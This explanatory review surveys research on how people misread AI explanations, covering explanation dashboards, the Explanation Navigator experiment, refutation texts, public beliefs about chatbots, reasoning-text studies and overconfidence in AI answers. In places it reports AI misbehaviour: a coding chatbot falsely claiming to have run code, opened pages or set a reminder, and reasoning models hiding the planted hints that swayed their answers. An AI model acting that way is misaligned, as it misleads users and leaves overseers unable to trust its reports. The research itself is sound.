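Designers could print a warning under a chart that people misread. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, give the example of a chart about one patient's diabetes risk, with a disclaimer that glucose isn't necessarily the most important factor for everyone. They doubt that such warnings are enough, because any explanation leaves out so much that listing every omission would overwhelm people, and a warning doesn't supply the information the reader wanted.

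### Adding a second explanation

Their alternative is a *complementary explanation*, which provides the information that people are likely to get wrong from the first one. A designer lists what each available explanation shows and leaves out, then looks for a second explanation that adds new information without repeating much. The new information may be at another level, such as all cases instead of one, but the two explanations should share enough for readers to connect them. Decision rules are a poor complement to a counterfactual because both describe which inputs lead to which outcome. Global feature importance is also a poor complement, because people may not be able to relate the model's overall behaviour to a change in one person's inputs.

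Xuan and colleagues express this trade-off with three quantities. H(X) is the amount of intelligible information in explanation X, I(X;Y) is the amount X and Y share, and IG(Y,X) = H(Y) − I(X;Y) is the amount Y adds for someone who already has X. For a given Y, IG is largest when the explanations share nothing, but then readers can't connect them, so the ideal overlap is small but not zero. The notation comes from information theory, but the paper suggests only stand-ins for H, such as an explanation's length or the number of new concepts in it, and doesn't explain how to calculate the overlap. In practice, a designer would have to judge how well two explanations fit together.

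In one example, a feature importance chart shows cholesterol as the biggest contributor to a patient's predicted risk of a heart attack. The patient might conclude that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough. A counterfactual corrects this by showing that lower blood pressure combined with more exercise would change the prediction. The counterfactual on its own could make those two inputs seem the most important, and the chart corrects that.

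The paper includes no test with users, and later interviews suggest that people may not combine explanations correctly. Xuan and colleagues showed nine people three explanations of Alex's credit score, first separately and then together on one dashboard. Together, the explanations contained the answers to all four interview questions, but participants often stuck with one explanation they found intuitive and kept using it for questions it couldn't answer.

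Participants used the other explanations mainly to confirm what they already thought. One had judged the importance of inputs from the ICE curves, and when the importance chart seemed to match, took this as proof that the curves show importance. Another saw that a curve peaked at Alex's number of loans and concluded that this number had raised the score. Loans didn't appear in the counterfactual, which this person took as confirmation. A third couldn't see "what the decrease and increase are for" in the importance chart, and ignored it.

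Agreement between two explanations can easily be a coincidence. The invented lender's counterfactual involves two fewer loans and one more year of payments, and its importance chart has a longer bar for loans. An applicant who believes that a bigger number in a counterfactual means a more important input would think the chart confirms this. But if the lender had written the extra year as 12 months, payments would have the bigger number, and the chart would be the same.

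### Letting people ask questions

In the last stage of the interviews, participants chose one explanation and asked a chatbot about it. A language model matched each question to a suitable explanation, which ordinary software then calculated. The chatbot made the right information easier to find, but it often didn't correct misreadings. One person compared local feature importance with the global version and found it "very confusing" that the order of the inputs differed. The chatbot hadn't explained that the two charts measure different things. Another person read about feature importance and still thought that the inputs in a counterfactual must be the important ones.

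Everyone had used the dashboard before the chatbot, so they had already answered the same questions twice and may have been reluctant to change their minds.

Larger experiments on asking questions have had mixed results. The most encouraging, *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2023), gave 120 people explanations of image-recognition models. Half then chatted for about 15 minutes with a human expert they believed was an AI system, while the other half reread the material for 15 minutes. Before and after this, participants had to pick the most accurate of three models. The models had given identical answers for the test pictures, so only their explanations differed.

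| Explanation | After chatting with the expert | After rereading |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 38% → 53% correct | 37% → 40% correct |
| Grad-CAM (a heat map on the image) | 82% → 92% correct | 81% → 79% correct |

Random guessing would be right a third of the time, so the conversation clearly helped. But the researchers deliberately picked pictures for which the better models had more sensible-looking explanations. That is a fair way to test whether people can read the explanations, though it doesn't test whether they know the explanations' limits. Someone who learned that sensible highlighting means an accurate model would have learned a rule that doesn't always hold.

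Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, then trained a model to answer such questions without the expert. The model generated its own practice conversations, and a detector that was right about 80% of the time filtered out false statements. In a test with 60 people, those who used the trained model understood the explanations better than those who used the original model or read on their own.

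Two other experiments found no such benefit. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people judged loan applications with advice from an AI. Some could open five kinds of explanation on a dashboard, and others got the same explanations through a chatbot. Chatbots with fixed options did not significantly improve understanding. People who used a free-text chatbot running on GPT-4 scored lower than dashboard users on a measure that compared the inputs behind their own decisions with the inputs that most affected the AI's advice. This measure is imperfect because people can understand a model and still disagree with it, but the GPT-4 group seldom disagreed. When their own first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer only 11% of the time, compared with 29% for the dashboard group.

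*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) reports the other experiment, a pilot in which 42 people worked with a deliberately flawed model that predicted bike rentals. They had either a chatbot or fixed written guidance to help them. The chatbot group answered 50% of questions about the model correctly, and the other group 47%. On questions about where the model went wrong, the chatbot group scored 34% and the other group 31%. The pilot was too small to rule out a 10-percentage-point improvement from the chatbot on either score.

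A human expert may notice that a question rests on a misunderstanding and correct it, but the chatbot in the interviews wasn't programmed to do that.

### Explaining why an inference fails

Science teachers have a similar problem, because students can keep a misconception when they read only the correct information. In a *refutation text*, the author states a common mistake, says it is wrong and gives the correct account. One theory is that people revise a belief more readily when they think of both ideas at once and notice the conflict.

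*The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 71 articles that compared refutation texts with ordinary ones. Refutation texts improved the accuracy of people's beliefs by 0.37 standard deviations, which means that a random reader of a refutation text would have more accurate beliefs than a random reader of an ordinary text about 60% of the time. Some researchers had worried that repeating a misconception would make it more believable by making it more familiar, but the evidence suggests that such backfire effects are rare and small.

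Xuan and colleagues applied the same principle to explanations of AI in a chatbot called the Explanation Navigator. Suppose the refused loan applicant looks at the importance chart and asks whether more loans would raise their score. The Navigator would respond in four steps:

1. It identifies what the applicant wants to know, which is the effect of changing the number of loans.
2. It checks whether the chart on the screen contains the answer. To do this, it uses a prepared description of each type of explanation, covering its purpose, how software generates it and which conclusions it can't support. In this case, the chart doesn't contain the answer.
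3. It tells the applicant why. The bar compares their four loans with the typical applicant's two, and doesn't show what any other number would do.
4. It adds an explanation that does contain the answer, such as the ICE curve for loans, and tells the applicant why this one is suitable. The curve peaks at two loans, so a fifth wouldn't help.

If the chart contains the answer, the Navigator gives it directly. As with progressive disclosure, people don't have to read everything at once, because they see only the limit that affects their question.

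### Testing the Navigator

Xuan and colleagues tested the Navigator online with 316 people, 71% of whom reported less than moderate familiarity with AI. Each person studied either importance charts or ICE curves for two credit applicants. The researchers randomly gave each person a brief note on what the explanation shows, a chatbot that stopped after the third step, or the full Navigator. People with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each applicant.

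Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants. They had the same type of explanation as before, but no chatbot. The explanation contained the answers to four of the questions. For the other six, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Help before the test | Importance chart, answerable questions | Importance chart, unanswerable questions | ICE curves, unanswerable questions |
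|---|---|---|---|
| Brief note | 67.6% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot without the fourth step | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full Navigator | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

On the unanswerable questions, the full Navigator beat the brief note by 37 percentage points for importance charts and 44 for ICE curves. The fourth step accounted for 16 and 26 of those points, respectively. Seeing a second explanation may have helped people recognise the limits of the first because the contrast made it clearer what each one is for.

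On the answerable questions, the Navigator group did about 13 points better than the group with the note, for both types of explanation. So people hadn't simply learned to choose "cannot tell", which would have lowered their scores. The full Navigator had no significant advantage over the shorter version on these questions.

The paper's overall scores don't quite match these figures. For example, four questions at 80.4% and six at 65.7% average 71.6%, but the paper gives 76.0%. Its score for people with only the note is too high by a similar amount, so the improvement is nearly the same whether it is calculated from the overall scores or from these figures.

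Neither chatbot made the explanations seem significantly easier to understand. People who used the shorter chatbot rated the importance charts as less detailed than people with the note did, probably because they had just learned what the charts leave out. Even after using the full Navigator, people got more than a third of the unanswerable questions wrong.

The evidence for the fourth step is good, because the two chatbot groups had the same instructions and took about the same time. The third step is harder to assess. People with only the note finished in about 10 minutes, compared with 16 for the chatbot groups, who were also told to find out what the explanation could and couldn't show. Extra time and attention may explain part of the chatbot groups' advantage.

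The experiment also had no group whose chatbot offered a second explanation without saying why the first fell short. The researchers left this group out because that approach hadn't worked reliably in the interviews. Since nobody took a test beforehand, the results show that Navigator users misread the explanations less, but not that anyone gave up a misreading they already had.

The researchers were testing their own system. They had used misreadings from the interviews to write its descriptions of the explanations, and the test covered the same kinds of misreading. Some of the questions they suggested to chatbot users also resembled the test questions. For example, one suggested question was whether the chart shows which factors matter most for this applicant or for all applicants, and a test question was whether a particular factor was the most important for all applicants. The Navigator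 may help less with misreadings that its designers didn't anticipate.

### What happens to a misreading that nobody voices?

The Navigator can correct a misreading only if the user asks a question that reveals it. An applicant who wonders whether more loans would help can ask, but one who is already sure has no reason to. In the earlier quiz on what explanations leave out, people who drew unsupported conclusions were often more confident than people who recognised that they couldn't tell. The readers who most need correcting may therefore be the least likely to ask.

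The experiment avoided this problem by requiring everyone to ask questions and suggesting some. Under those conditions, 77.5% of the questions went beyond what the explanation could answer, so the Navigator had plenty to correct. Customers at home might ask nothing. In the bike-rental pilot by Kruschel and colleagues, participants made only modest use of the help, even though they spent 74 minutes on average and could earn a bonus for accurate predictions. Asking isn't always enough either. The Navigator chose a suitable tool for 83 of the 100 user questions that the researchers checked.

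A refutation text addresses a mistake before anyone asks about it, so it could reach people who never ask, though only for the misreadings its writer expects. The lender could print "A negative bar does not mean that you should increase this number" under its chart, next to the ICE curve. None of these studies tested a refutation text. The note in the Navigator experiment described what the explanation shows but didn't refute a particular mistake.

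### Do the gains last?

Participants took the test soon after using the Navigator, so nobody knows whether they would recognise the same limits a month later. Research on refutation texts is fairly encouraging. In Mason and Geller's *Overcoming Science Misconceptions*, 95 students read refutation texts on some science topics and versions without the refutation on others. With refutation, the share of misconceptions that students believed fell from 61% to 21%, then rose to 29% after two weeks. Without it, the share fell from 66% to 40%, then rose to 45%. Some earlier studies found that the benefit disappeared over time, but Danielson and colleagues found no clear sign that it depends on how long researchers wait before testing people.

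Misreadings of charts may be harder to correct than misconceptions about science. A student who learns what causes the seasons has one belief to replace, but someone who assumes that a steep line means an important input may repeat the mistake with every new chart. Navigator users did apply what they had learned to new applicants, but the type of explanation and the credit model stayed the same. Xuan and colleagues didn't test whether learning the limits of an importance chart would make people more careful with a counterfactual.

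## What do people get wrong about how a chatbot reaches its answers?

Many people never see an importance chart, but about half of US adults use chatbots (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *What do Americans think AI is?*, 2026). These users have beliefs about how a chatbot works before they read anything it writes about itself. A chatbot's explanations are also in ordinary language, which doesn't seem to need interpreting.

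A chatbot runs on a *language model*, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. To answer a question, the model predicts a short piece of text, adds it to the conversation, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Companies also train their models to give answers that people rate as helpful. Many chatbots can search the web or run programs. *Reasoning models* write out reasoning before they answer.

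### The chatbot as a search engine

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults what a chatbot does when someone asks it a question. According to *How do people think AI works?* (2026), an analysis of the published data, 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database. Only 28% chose the option counted as correct in the analysis, which was that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. 21% thought it follows a prewritten script, and 6% thought a person in the background writes the reply. Regular users did no better, with 27% correct. The internet radio listeners who used AuPair for five days also learned very little about how it worked.

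Only 51% knew that AI "hallucination" means making things up, and 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind. The share who expect mistakes is probably higher than 51%, because some people just didn't know the term. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports a US survey of 1,503 people from the same year, in which 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. About three quarters of those who answered a question about checking its output said they check it at least sometimes. Participants disliked general warnings about mistakes and responded better to guidance on checking.

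So people can know that chatbots are unreliable without knowing why. The reason matters, because someone who thinks a chatbot copies answers from a database might expect some entries to be out of date, but wouldn't expect it to invent a source.

Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 students use Copilot, the chatbot in Microsoft's Edge browser, and interviewed them about it. The students most often saw it as a search engine that summarizes its results. This is fairly accurate for Copilot, which runs a web search and bases its answer on what it finds. But the students also assumed it picks the most popular information, and many expected the same question to get the same answer later if the sources hadn't changed.

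They trusted the links in Copilot's answers, usually without opening them. One student asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and assumed that a linked page was reliable because it came from a National Health Service trust. When the interviewer asked what the page was about, it turned out to describe "Sage & Thyme", a training course on talking to people in distress. The student began to doubt the answer a little, but still thought it was correct because it sounded logical. Thinking of Copilot as a search engine helps people understand where its material comes from, but it doesn't help them judge whether a linked page supports the sentence next to it, because the model writes that sentence itself.

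The students also disagreed about how long a prompt should be. Some wrote long, detailed prompts because they thought these produced more detailed answers, while others kept prompts short because they thought Copilot missed details in long ones. When an answer was poor, they often blamed their own wording. None of them asked Copilot how it had produced its answers, so even a chatbot that could correct misreadings, as the Explanation Navigator does, would have had no question to answer.

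### Asking for things the chatbot can't do

People also misjudge what a particular chatbot can do. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, looked for such mistakes in 11,429 conversations involving the programming language Python. The conversations took place in 2023 and 2024 on a free, text-only chatbot that couldn't open web pages, run code or remember earlier conversations. Language models flagged requests that seemed to assume it could do these things. The researchers then read the flagged conversations and found 450 with at least one such request.

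| What the user seemed to expect | Conversations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Opening web pages or other online material | 221 | "look at this website, it shows how to create lag in mlforecast" |
| Working like a calculator | 85 | "compute the integral of x^(-1/3) from 0 to 27" |
| Running code | 84 | "can you run the above code and test if it works" |
| Making images, sound or video | 62 | "draw a picture for function gauss(0,1)" |
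| Remembering an earlier conversation | 8 | "do you remember our last convo?" |

A few other users expected the chatbot to control their computer, know the latest version of some software, or obey a command to clear the conversation.

The chatbot often encouraged these beliefs. It explicitly said it lacked an ability in only about 25% of the conversations about web pages and 36% of those about running code. In other conversations, it summarized a linked page as describing a method the page didn't contain, claimed to have tested code, and told one person it had set a reminder for a phone call. Another user asked for the temperature of the Earth, got a wrong answer equivalent to about −272 °C, and moved on to the next problem.

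Some mistakes lasted longer than others. O'Brien and colleagues, who counted each internet address as one user, found that 18% of users who expected the chatbot to open web pages made this mistake in more than one conversation. Some users repeated a request for a picture within a conversation, but nobody asked for an image, sound or video in a second one. One likely reason is that a missing picture is obvious, while an invented summary of a web page looks like a real one. But people whose requests visibly failed may also have stopped using the chatbot.

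The conversations don't show what anyone believed. Some users may have been testing the chatbot, and others seem to have pasted in homework without thinking about what it could do. The 450 conversations are also a poor measure of how common these beliefs are, since the screening could have missed some. Many current chatbots can search the web, run code and make images, so most of these requests would now be reasonable. Users still need to know whether the chatbot opened a page or ran a program, and its claim that it did may be false.

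### Beliefs that are partly true

Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that common beliefs about language models tend to start from something true and take it too far.

| Belief | What is true in it | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It's just autocomplete | Training begins with predicting the next piece of text | Later training and tools such as web search change what the whole system can do |
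| It gives the average of the internet | The model learns which continuations are likely | Bland answers come largely from settings and training that the company chose |
| It copies its training data | It sometimes reproduces passages word for word | Most of its output recombines patterns from many sources |
| It remembers everything about me, or nothing | Ordinary use doesn't change the model | The product may store information about a user and give it to the model again later |
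| Its safety training is a filter that someone could remove | Some products do have separate filters | The training changes the same numbers that encode the model's knowledge |
| It thinks like a person, or it understands nothing | It can do many tasks without a humanlike mind | Doing a task well doesn't prove that it has beliefs or feelings, and lacking a body doesn't prove that it has no understanding at all |

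Lin traces these mistakes to four distinctions that people overlook. They confuse a model's initial training with the finished product, and everything the model could write with one particular answer. They also confuse what the model learned in training with what is in the current conversation or in outside storage, and being able to do a task with having intentions. To find out whether a chatbot "remembers" something, a user would need to know where the product stores it.

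This is a conceptual proposal without new data, so it doesn't show how many people hold each belief. But it raises a problem with the survey question about what a chatbot does. If someone takes the supposedly correct answer, guessing the next words, as a full description, it comes close to the first belief in Lin's table. A chatbot with web search both looks things up and predicts text, but the survey apparently offered no option that combined the two. Some of the 45% may have been thinking of a real search, though a search doesn't retrieve an "exact answer" from a database either.

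### Machine, tool or companion

Beliefs about chatbots also depend on how other people describe them. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three short videos or no video. All three explained how language models learn from data. One then presented the models as machines and described how they generate text, another presented them as tools and focused on the tasks they suit, and the third presented them as possible companions with intentions of their own.

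Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities. The researchers used a statistical method to sort the capacities into three groups.

| Capacities | After the companion video | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as knowing or remembering things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, including having intentions and being self-aware | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

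The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each. The overall effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, so viewers had drawn further conclusions for themselves. Still, their average rating was 2.15 out of 7, so most of them continued to doubt that language models have intentions or feelings. The machine and tool videos didn't change these ratings, but they made people more confident that they could get a language model to do what they wanted.

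People who attributed more of a mind to language models didn't trust them more. Those who watched the companion video rated their trust in the output at 4.31, compared with 4.77 for those who watched the tool video. The researchers didn't score the mental capacity ratings as right or wrong, so the experiment shows that beliefs changed, but not whether they became less accurate.

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants. The companion video had the same effect on beliefs. To test reliance, they also had participants answer eight factual questions with help from an invented chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's responses gave the wrong answer, and half contradicted themselves, whether or not the answer was right. For example, one response contained the claims that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and that diving there is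 banned.

The videos made no significant difference to overall reliance. People gave the same answer as Theta between 74% and 77% of the time, whichever video they had seen. They agreed with 85% of the consistent responses and 62% of the contradictory ones. The machine video widened this gap to 87% and 57%.

Thinking of a chatbot as a machine may therefore make people a little more alert to contradictions, but it doesn't help them spot a wrong answer that is consistent. Participants didn't agree with Theta any less when it was wrong (80%) than when it was right (71%), presumably because the researchers had chosen questions that few people could answer. Contradictory responses were right as often as consistent ones, so rejecting them wouldn't by itself make anyone more accurate. A real chatbot would probably contradict itself less often than Theta. Chen and colleagues used only one video for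 each message, so the effect may depend on how they made the videos.

Using Theta partly undid the effect of the companion video. People who watched the video and then worked with Theta gave lower cognitive ratings than those who rated language models right after watching (5.41 versus 5.83). Experience can therefore correct some impressions, even though regular users in the survey knew no more than others about how chatbots produce text.

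### Which sentence led to which?

Reasoning text seems to show more directly how a chatbot reached a particular answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in such a text influenced a later one. They argue that people who get this wrong will also misunderstand how the model used the text to reach its answer.

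By their definition, a sentence depends on an earlier one if removing the earlier one changes it. Suppose the model M is solving problem q and has written the sentences s₁ to s₉. It then writes a tenth sentence, s₁₀. To find out whether s₁₀ depends on s₄, the researchers delete s₄, leave everything else in place, and let the model write the tenth sentence again. The sentence depends on s₄ if the two versions differ in meaning:

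M(q, s₁ … s₉) ≠ M(q, s₁ … s₉ without s₄)

Two open models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, solved the same 15 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, producing 30 reasoning texts. The models always produced the most likely continuation, so a changed sentence had to result from the deletion, not chance. Another language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were. The researchers counted ratings of 2 or lower as a change and 8 or higher as no change, and ignored those in between. They checked a sample of 200 sentences by hand and found no errors in the ratings.

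They couldn't test the sentence immediately before the target. If they had deleted it, the model would simply have written it again.

Each test question showed a problem and the reasoning text up to a target sentence, with four of the earlier sentences marked. Only one of the four changed the target when deleted, and participants had to pick it. As a hint, they saw how the target would begin with that sentence deleted.

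One problem involves James, who runs 3 sprints of 60 metres, 3 times a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." These are the options:

| Option | Earlier text |
|---|---|
| A | "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?" |
| B | A restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres |
| C | "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." |
| D | An announcement that the model will start with the components of the problem |

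The correct answer is C, though B looks right because it contains the number. Without that sentence, the model's next one began with "So first, maybe I should find".

Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree took the 50-question test and could earn a bonus for a high score. On average they got 29% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The best participant scored 48%. A master's degree, a scientific or technical background and familiarity with reasoning text made no significant difference. People were no more likely to be right on questions they spent longer on.

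Participants often agreed on the wrong sentence. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of them picked the same sentence, and it was correct only 40% of the time, according to the results section. The abstract gives 42%, which isn't possible with 25 questions, because 10 correct answers make 40% and 11 make 44%. Across all 50 questions, the most popular sentence was also correct 40% of the time, which is better than guessing.

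Accuracy also varied widely between models, around the average of 29%. People got 38% of the questions about DeepSeek-R1's text right, but only 21% of those about Qwen-3's. The second figure is below chance, so people's intuitions about Qwen-3's text tended to mislead them. Each model had only about 25 questions, though, so another selection might give quite different results.

### What removing a sentence can show

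Levy and colleagues conclude that the story people construct from a model's reasoning text differs fundamentally from what the model does. Their results support a narrower conclusion, because a sentence can be based on information without depending on it as they define dependence.

The target sentence in the sprint example depends on each sprint being 60 metres. Option B contains that fact, but so does the problem itself. When the researchers delete B, the model can still get the number from the problem, so nothing changes. Deleting one source shows nothing about its role if the same information appears elsewhere. Similarly, removing one of a loan applicant's two faults changes nothing if either alone is enough for the penalty.

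In a problem about sheep, the target sentence multiplied Seattle's 20 sheep by 4. Most people picked an earlier sentence stating that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. That was a sensible choice, but the model had repeated the fact just before the target, so deleting the first mention made no difference. Reasoning text is repetitive, so this probably happens often.

A deletion may also change a later sentence without changing the answer. In another problem, DeepSeek-R1 calculated that 16 glasses cost $64 and then wrote, "Wait, is that right?" When the researchers deleted the first sentence of the text, "Okay, let's see," the model stated the total without asking that question. In a problem about dance classes, the model worked out a quarter of 16 by dividing by 4. After a deletion, it began to multiply 16 by 0.25 instead, which gives the same result. The researchers don't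 report whether any of their deletions changed a final answer.

Such dependencies can still matter. On a harder problem, the model might catch an error only if it stops to check, and few readers would guess that this could depend on an opening phrase. *Beware the Rationalization Trap!*, a position paper by Sevastjanova and El-Assady, suggests why people overlook this kind of influence. Most of us read for meaning and pay little attention to how a text is structured or what function its words serve. We then fill gaps in explanations of language models with our own intuitions about language. That would explain why someone might choose B over C, although Sevastjanova and El-Assady didn't test the idea.

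The experiment is good evidence that people can't tell, just by reading, which earlier sentence would change the next one if it were missing. The instructions asked them to identify that sentence, and they failed even with a hint. But the experiment doesn't show that people misunderstand what the answer is based on. Someone who reads the text about James may conclude that the model multiplied 3 by 3 by 60 to get 540, and none of the questions tested whether people can correctly work out how the answer was calculated.

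Another limitation is that the problems were easy. Both models solved all of them and may not have needed much reasoning text to do so. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that a task's difficulty affects how much the reasoning text influences the answer. Levy and colleagues expect their main finding to hold for other kinds of problems, but they tested only this kind.

### Does the text match the computation?

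A person could understand every sentence of a model's written reasoning and still be wrong about how the model reached its answer, because the text may not accurately reflect that process. The experiment by Levy and colleagues tests how well people judge the influence of sentences that did affect what the model wrote next, so it doesn't measure this kind of error.

Much of the evidence on whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful to how it reached its answer comes from experiments with planted hints. Researchers add a hint to a question, such as a sign that the user favours a particular answer. If the model then switches to that answer, the hint influenced it, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint. In 2023, Miles Turpin and collaborators found that models justified such answers without acknowledging the influence. In 2025, Yanda Chen and collaborators reported that the rate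 at which reasoning models mentioned hints they had used was often below 20%.

Someone who reads only a chatbot's answer may miss an influence that its reasoning text mentions. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases in which 12 open reasoning models gave the wrong answer that a hint pointed to. The reasoning text and the visible answer diverged in 55% of these cases. The rate ranged from 20% for one model to 95% for another, so a result for one chatbot may not apply to another.

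Planted hints are artificial, but similar problems occur without them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes research in which leading models gave inconsistent answers to matching questions. For example, a model may answer yes both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. This suggests that something missing from its reasoning text influenced at least one of the answers. Reasoning text can also leave out an important part of a decision without containing anything false.

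Other researchers test whether the answer needs the reasoning text. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removes one step at a time, as Levy and colleagues did, but checks whether the final answer changes. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the steps changed the answer when removed. For o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, the figure was 74% to 88% on five of the six tasks and 24% on the other, a set of medical questions.

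The paper interprets low figures like these as a sign that most of the text plays no part in producing the answer. That may be right, but the figures could also be low partly because of repetition, since removing one step may not change the answer if another step contains the same information. High figures don't prove that a text is faithful either, because an answer may depend on every step and also on a hint that none of the steps mentions.

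A correct answer does not guarantee that the reasoning before it is sound. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) documents invalid reasoning texts that accompany correct answers to grade-school maths problems, the kind Levy and colleagues used. *State over Tokens* (2025) cites experiments in which models trained to write irrelevant reasoning text still answered accurately. People may nevertheless take such text as a sign of ability, since *Watching AI Think* (2026) found that even short displays of "thinking" change how capable a chatbot seems.

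People can't find an influence on a chatbot's answer if the text leaves it out, however carefully they read. They would have to change the question and see whether the answer changes. For example, a user who suspects that a chatbot is just agreeing with them could ask the same question in a new conversation without giving their opinion.

When the model's reasoning text did shape the answer, a clearer layout might help people follow it. In a small study for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants looked for errors in reasoning texts and complained that the texts were long, repetitive and badly organized. They had trouble connecting premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself. Some searched the web or used their own knowledge to check individual steps. These checks can show whether a step is true, but not whether the model relied on it.

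## Why do written explanations make people too confident in an AI's answers?

People may use a chatbot's written explanation to judge whether its answer is right, even if they can't tell which parts of the text shaped the answer. This often works with human speakers, because someone who explains a subject clearly usually knows it. But a language model can write an equally clear explanation for a wrong answer. A chatbot's explanation is normally an argument that its answer is correct, not an account of how the model reached it.

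In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) measured how ChatGPT's explanations can mislead people. They asked 80 people, in five groups, to each judge whether 20 difficult claims were true. People with no help were right 59% of the time. An explanation from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, raised this to 74%. Ten passages from Wikipedia raised it to 73%, but took two and a half times as long to read. But the explanations helped only when they were right. People who read them judged 87% of the claims correctly when ChatGPT's verdict was correct and only 35% when it was wrong, compared with 49% for people who judged those same claims with no help.

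### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option. Researchers treat the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. This confidence is a fairly good guide to whether the answer is right, but users normally don't see it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) asked people to read an explanation and estimate the chance that the answer was right, then compared their estimates with the model's confidence.

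Suppose a chatbot answers ten questions, and a reader finds all ten explanations convincing.

| Questions | Right | Wrong | Model's confidence in each answer | Reader's confidence in each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five easier ones | 4 | 1 | 80% | 90% |
| Five harder ones | 2 | 3 | 40% | 90% |

*Calibration* is how well confidence matches accuracy. For example, a model might give ten answers, five with 80% confidence and five with 40%. If four of the first five and two of the second five are right, the model's calibration error is zero. A reader who expects nine of the ten to be right has an error of 0.30, because only six are. The *calibration gap* is the difference between the two errors, here 0.30.

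*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. To measure it, we pair each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The model is more confident in the right answer in 12 pairs, equally confident in both in 10, and less confident in the right answer in 2. If ties count as half, it scores 17 out of 24, or 0.71. The reader is equally confident in every answer, so every pair is a tie and the reader scores 0.50, the same as guessing. The *discrimination gap* is the difference between the two scores, 0.21. A more cautious reader who gave every answer 60% confidence would have no calibration error but still couldn't tell which answers to doubt.

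In the first experiment, 122 people each judged 40 AI answers, each shown with the model's ordinary explanation. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. All three models are old and much weaker than current ones.

| Model | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, people | Discrimination, model | Discrimination, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
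| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, whichever model they judged. The calibration gap was large for the exam questions, mostly because people were overconfident, but small for trivia. The researchers chose many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People would probably overestimate a more accurate chatbot by less, because there would be less room to overestimate it, but that wouldn't help them spot its mistakes.

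Participants also answered the exam questions themselves, and chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most participants evidently didn't know enough to correct the model. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging the model's answers on that subject.

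### Does more text persuade people more?

In a second experiment, with 179 other people, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations of three lengths. The long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest, at about nine words, stated only the answer and how sure the model was. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (discrimination of 0.54) than with the nine-word statements (0.57).

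Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training models on people's ratings may contribute to this overconfidence. People tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so models may learn to write explanations that make their answers seem more reliable than they are.

Reasoning text might cause less overconfidence, since it can include doubts and corrections that would warn a reader. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested this in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* with 752 people who played hiring managers and earned money for correct decisions. For each of 40 candidates, participants made a decision, saw a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and decided again. One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking, another saw a brief text with one line of reasoning, and a third saw an extensive text with three lines of reasoning that all led to the same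 recommendation.

For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI had the same two ratings, for education and experience. For the last 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, the factor that counted most. The researchers told them that the AI didn't have this rating.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI, same information | Agreement with the AI, person knows more | Gain in accuracy from knowing more |
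|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

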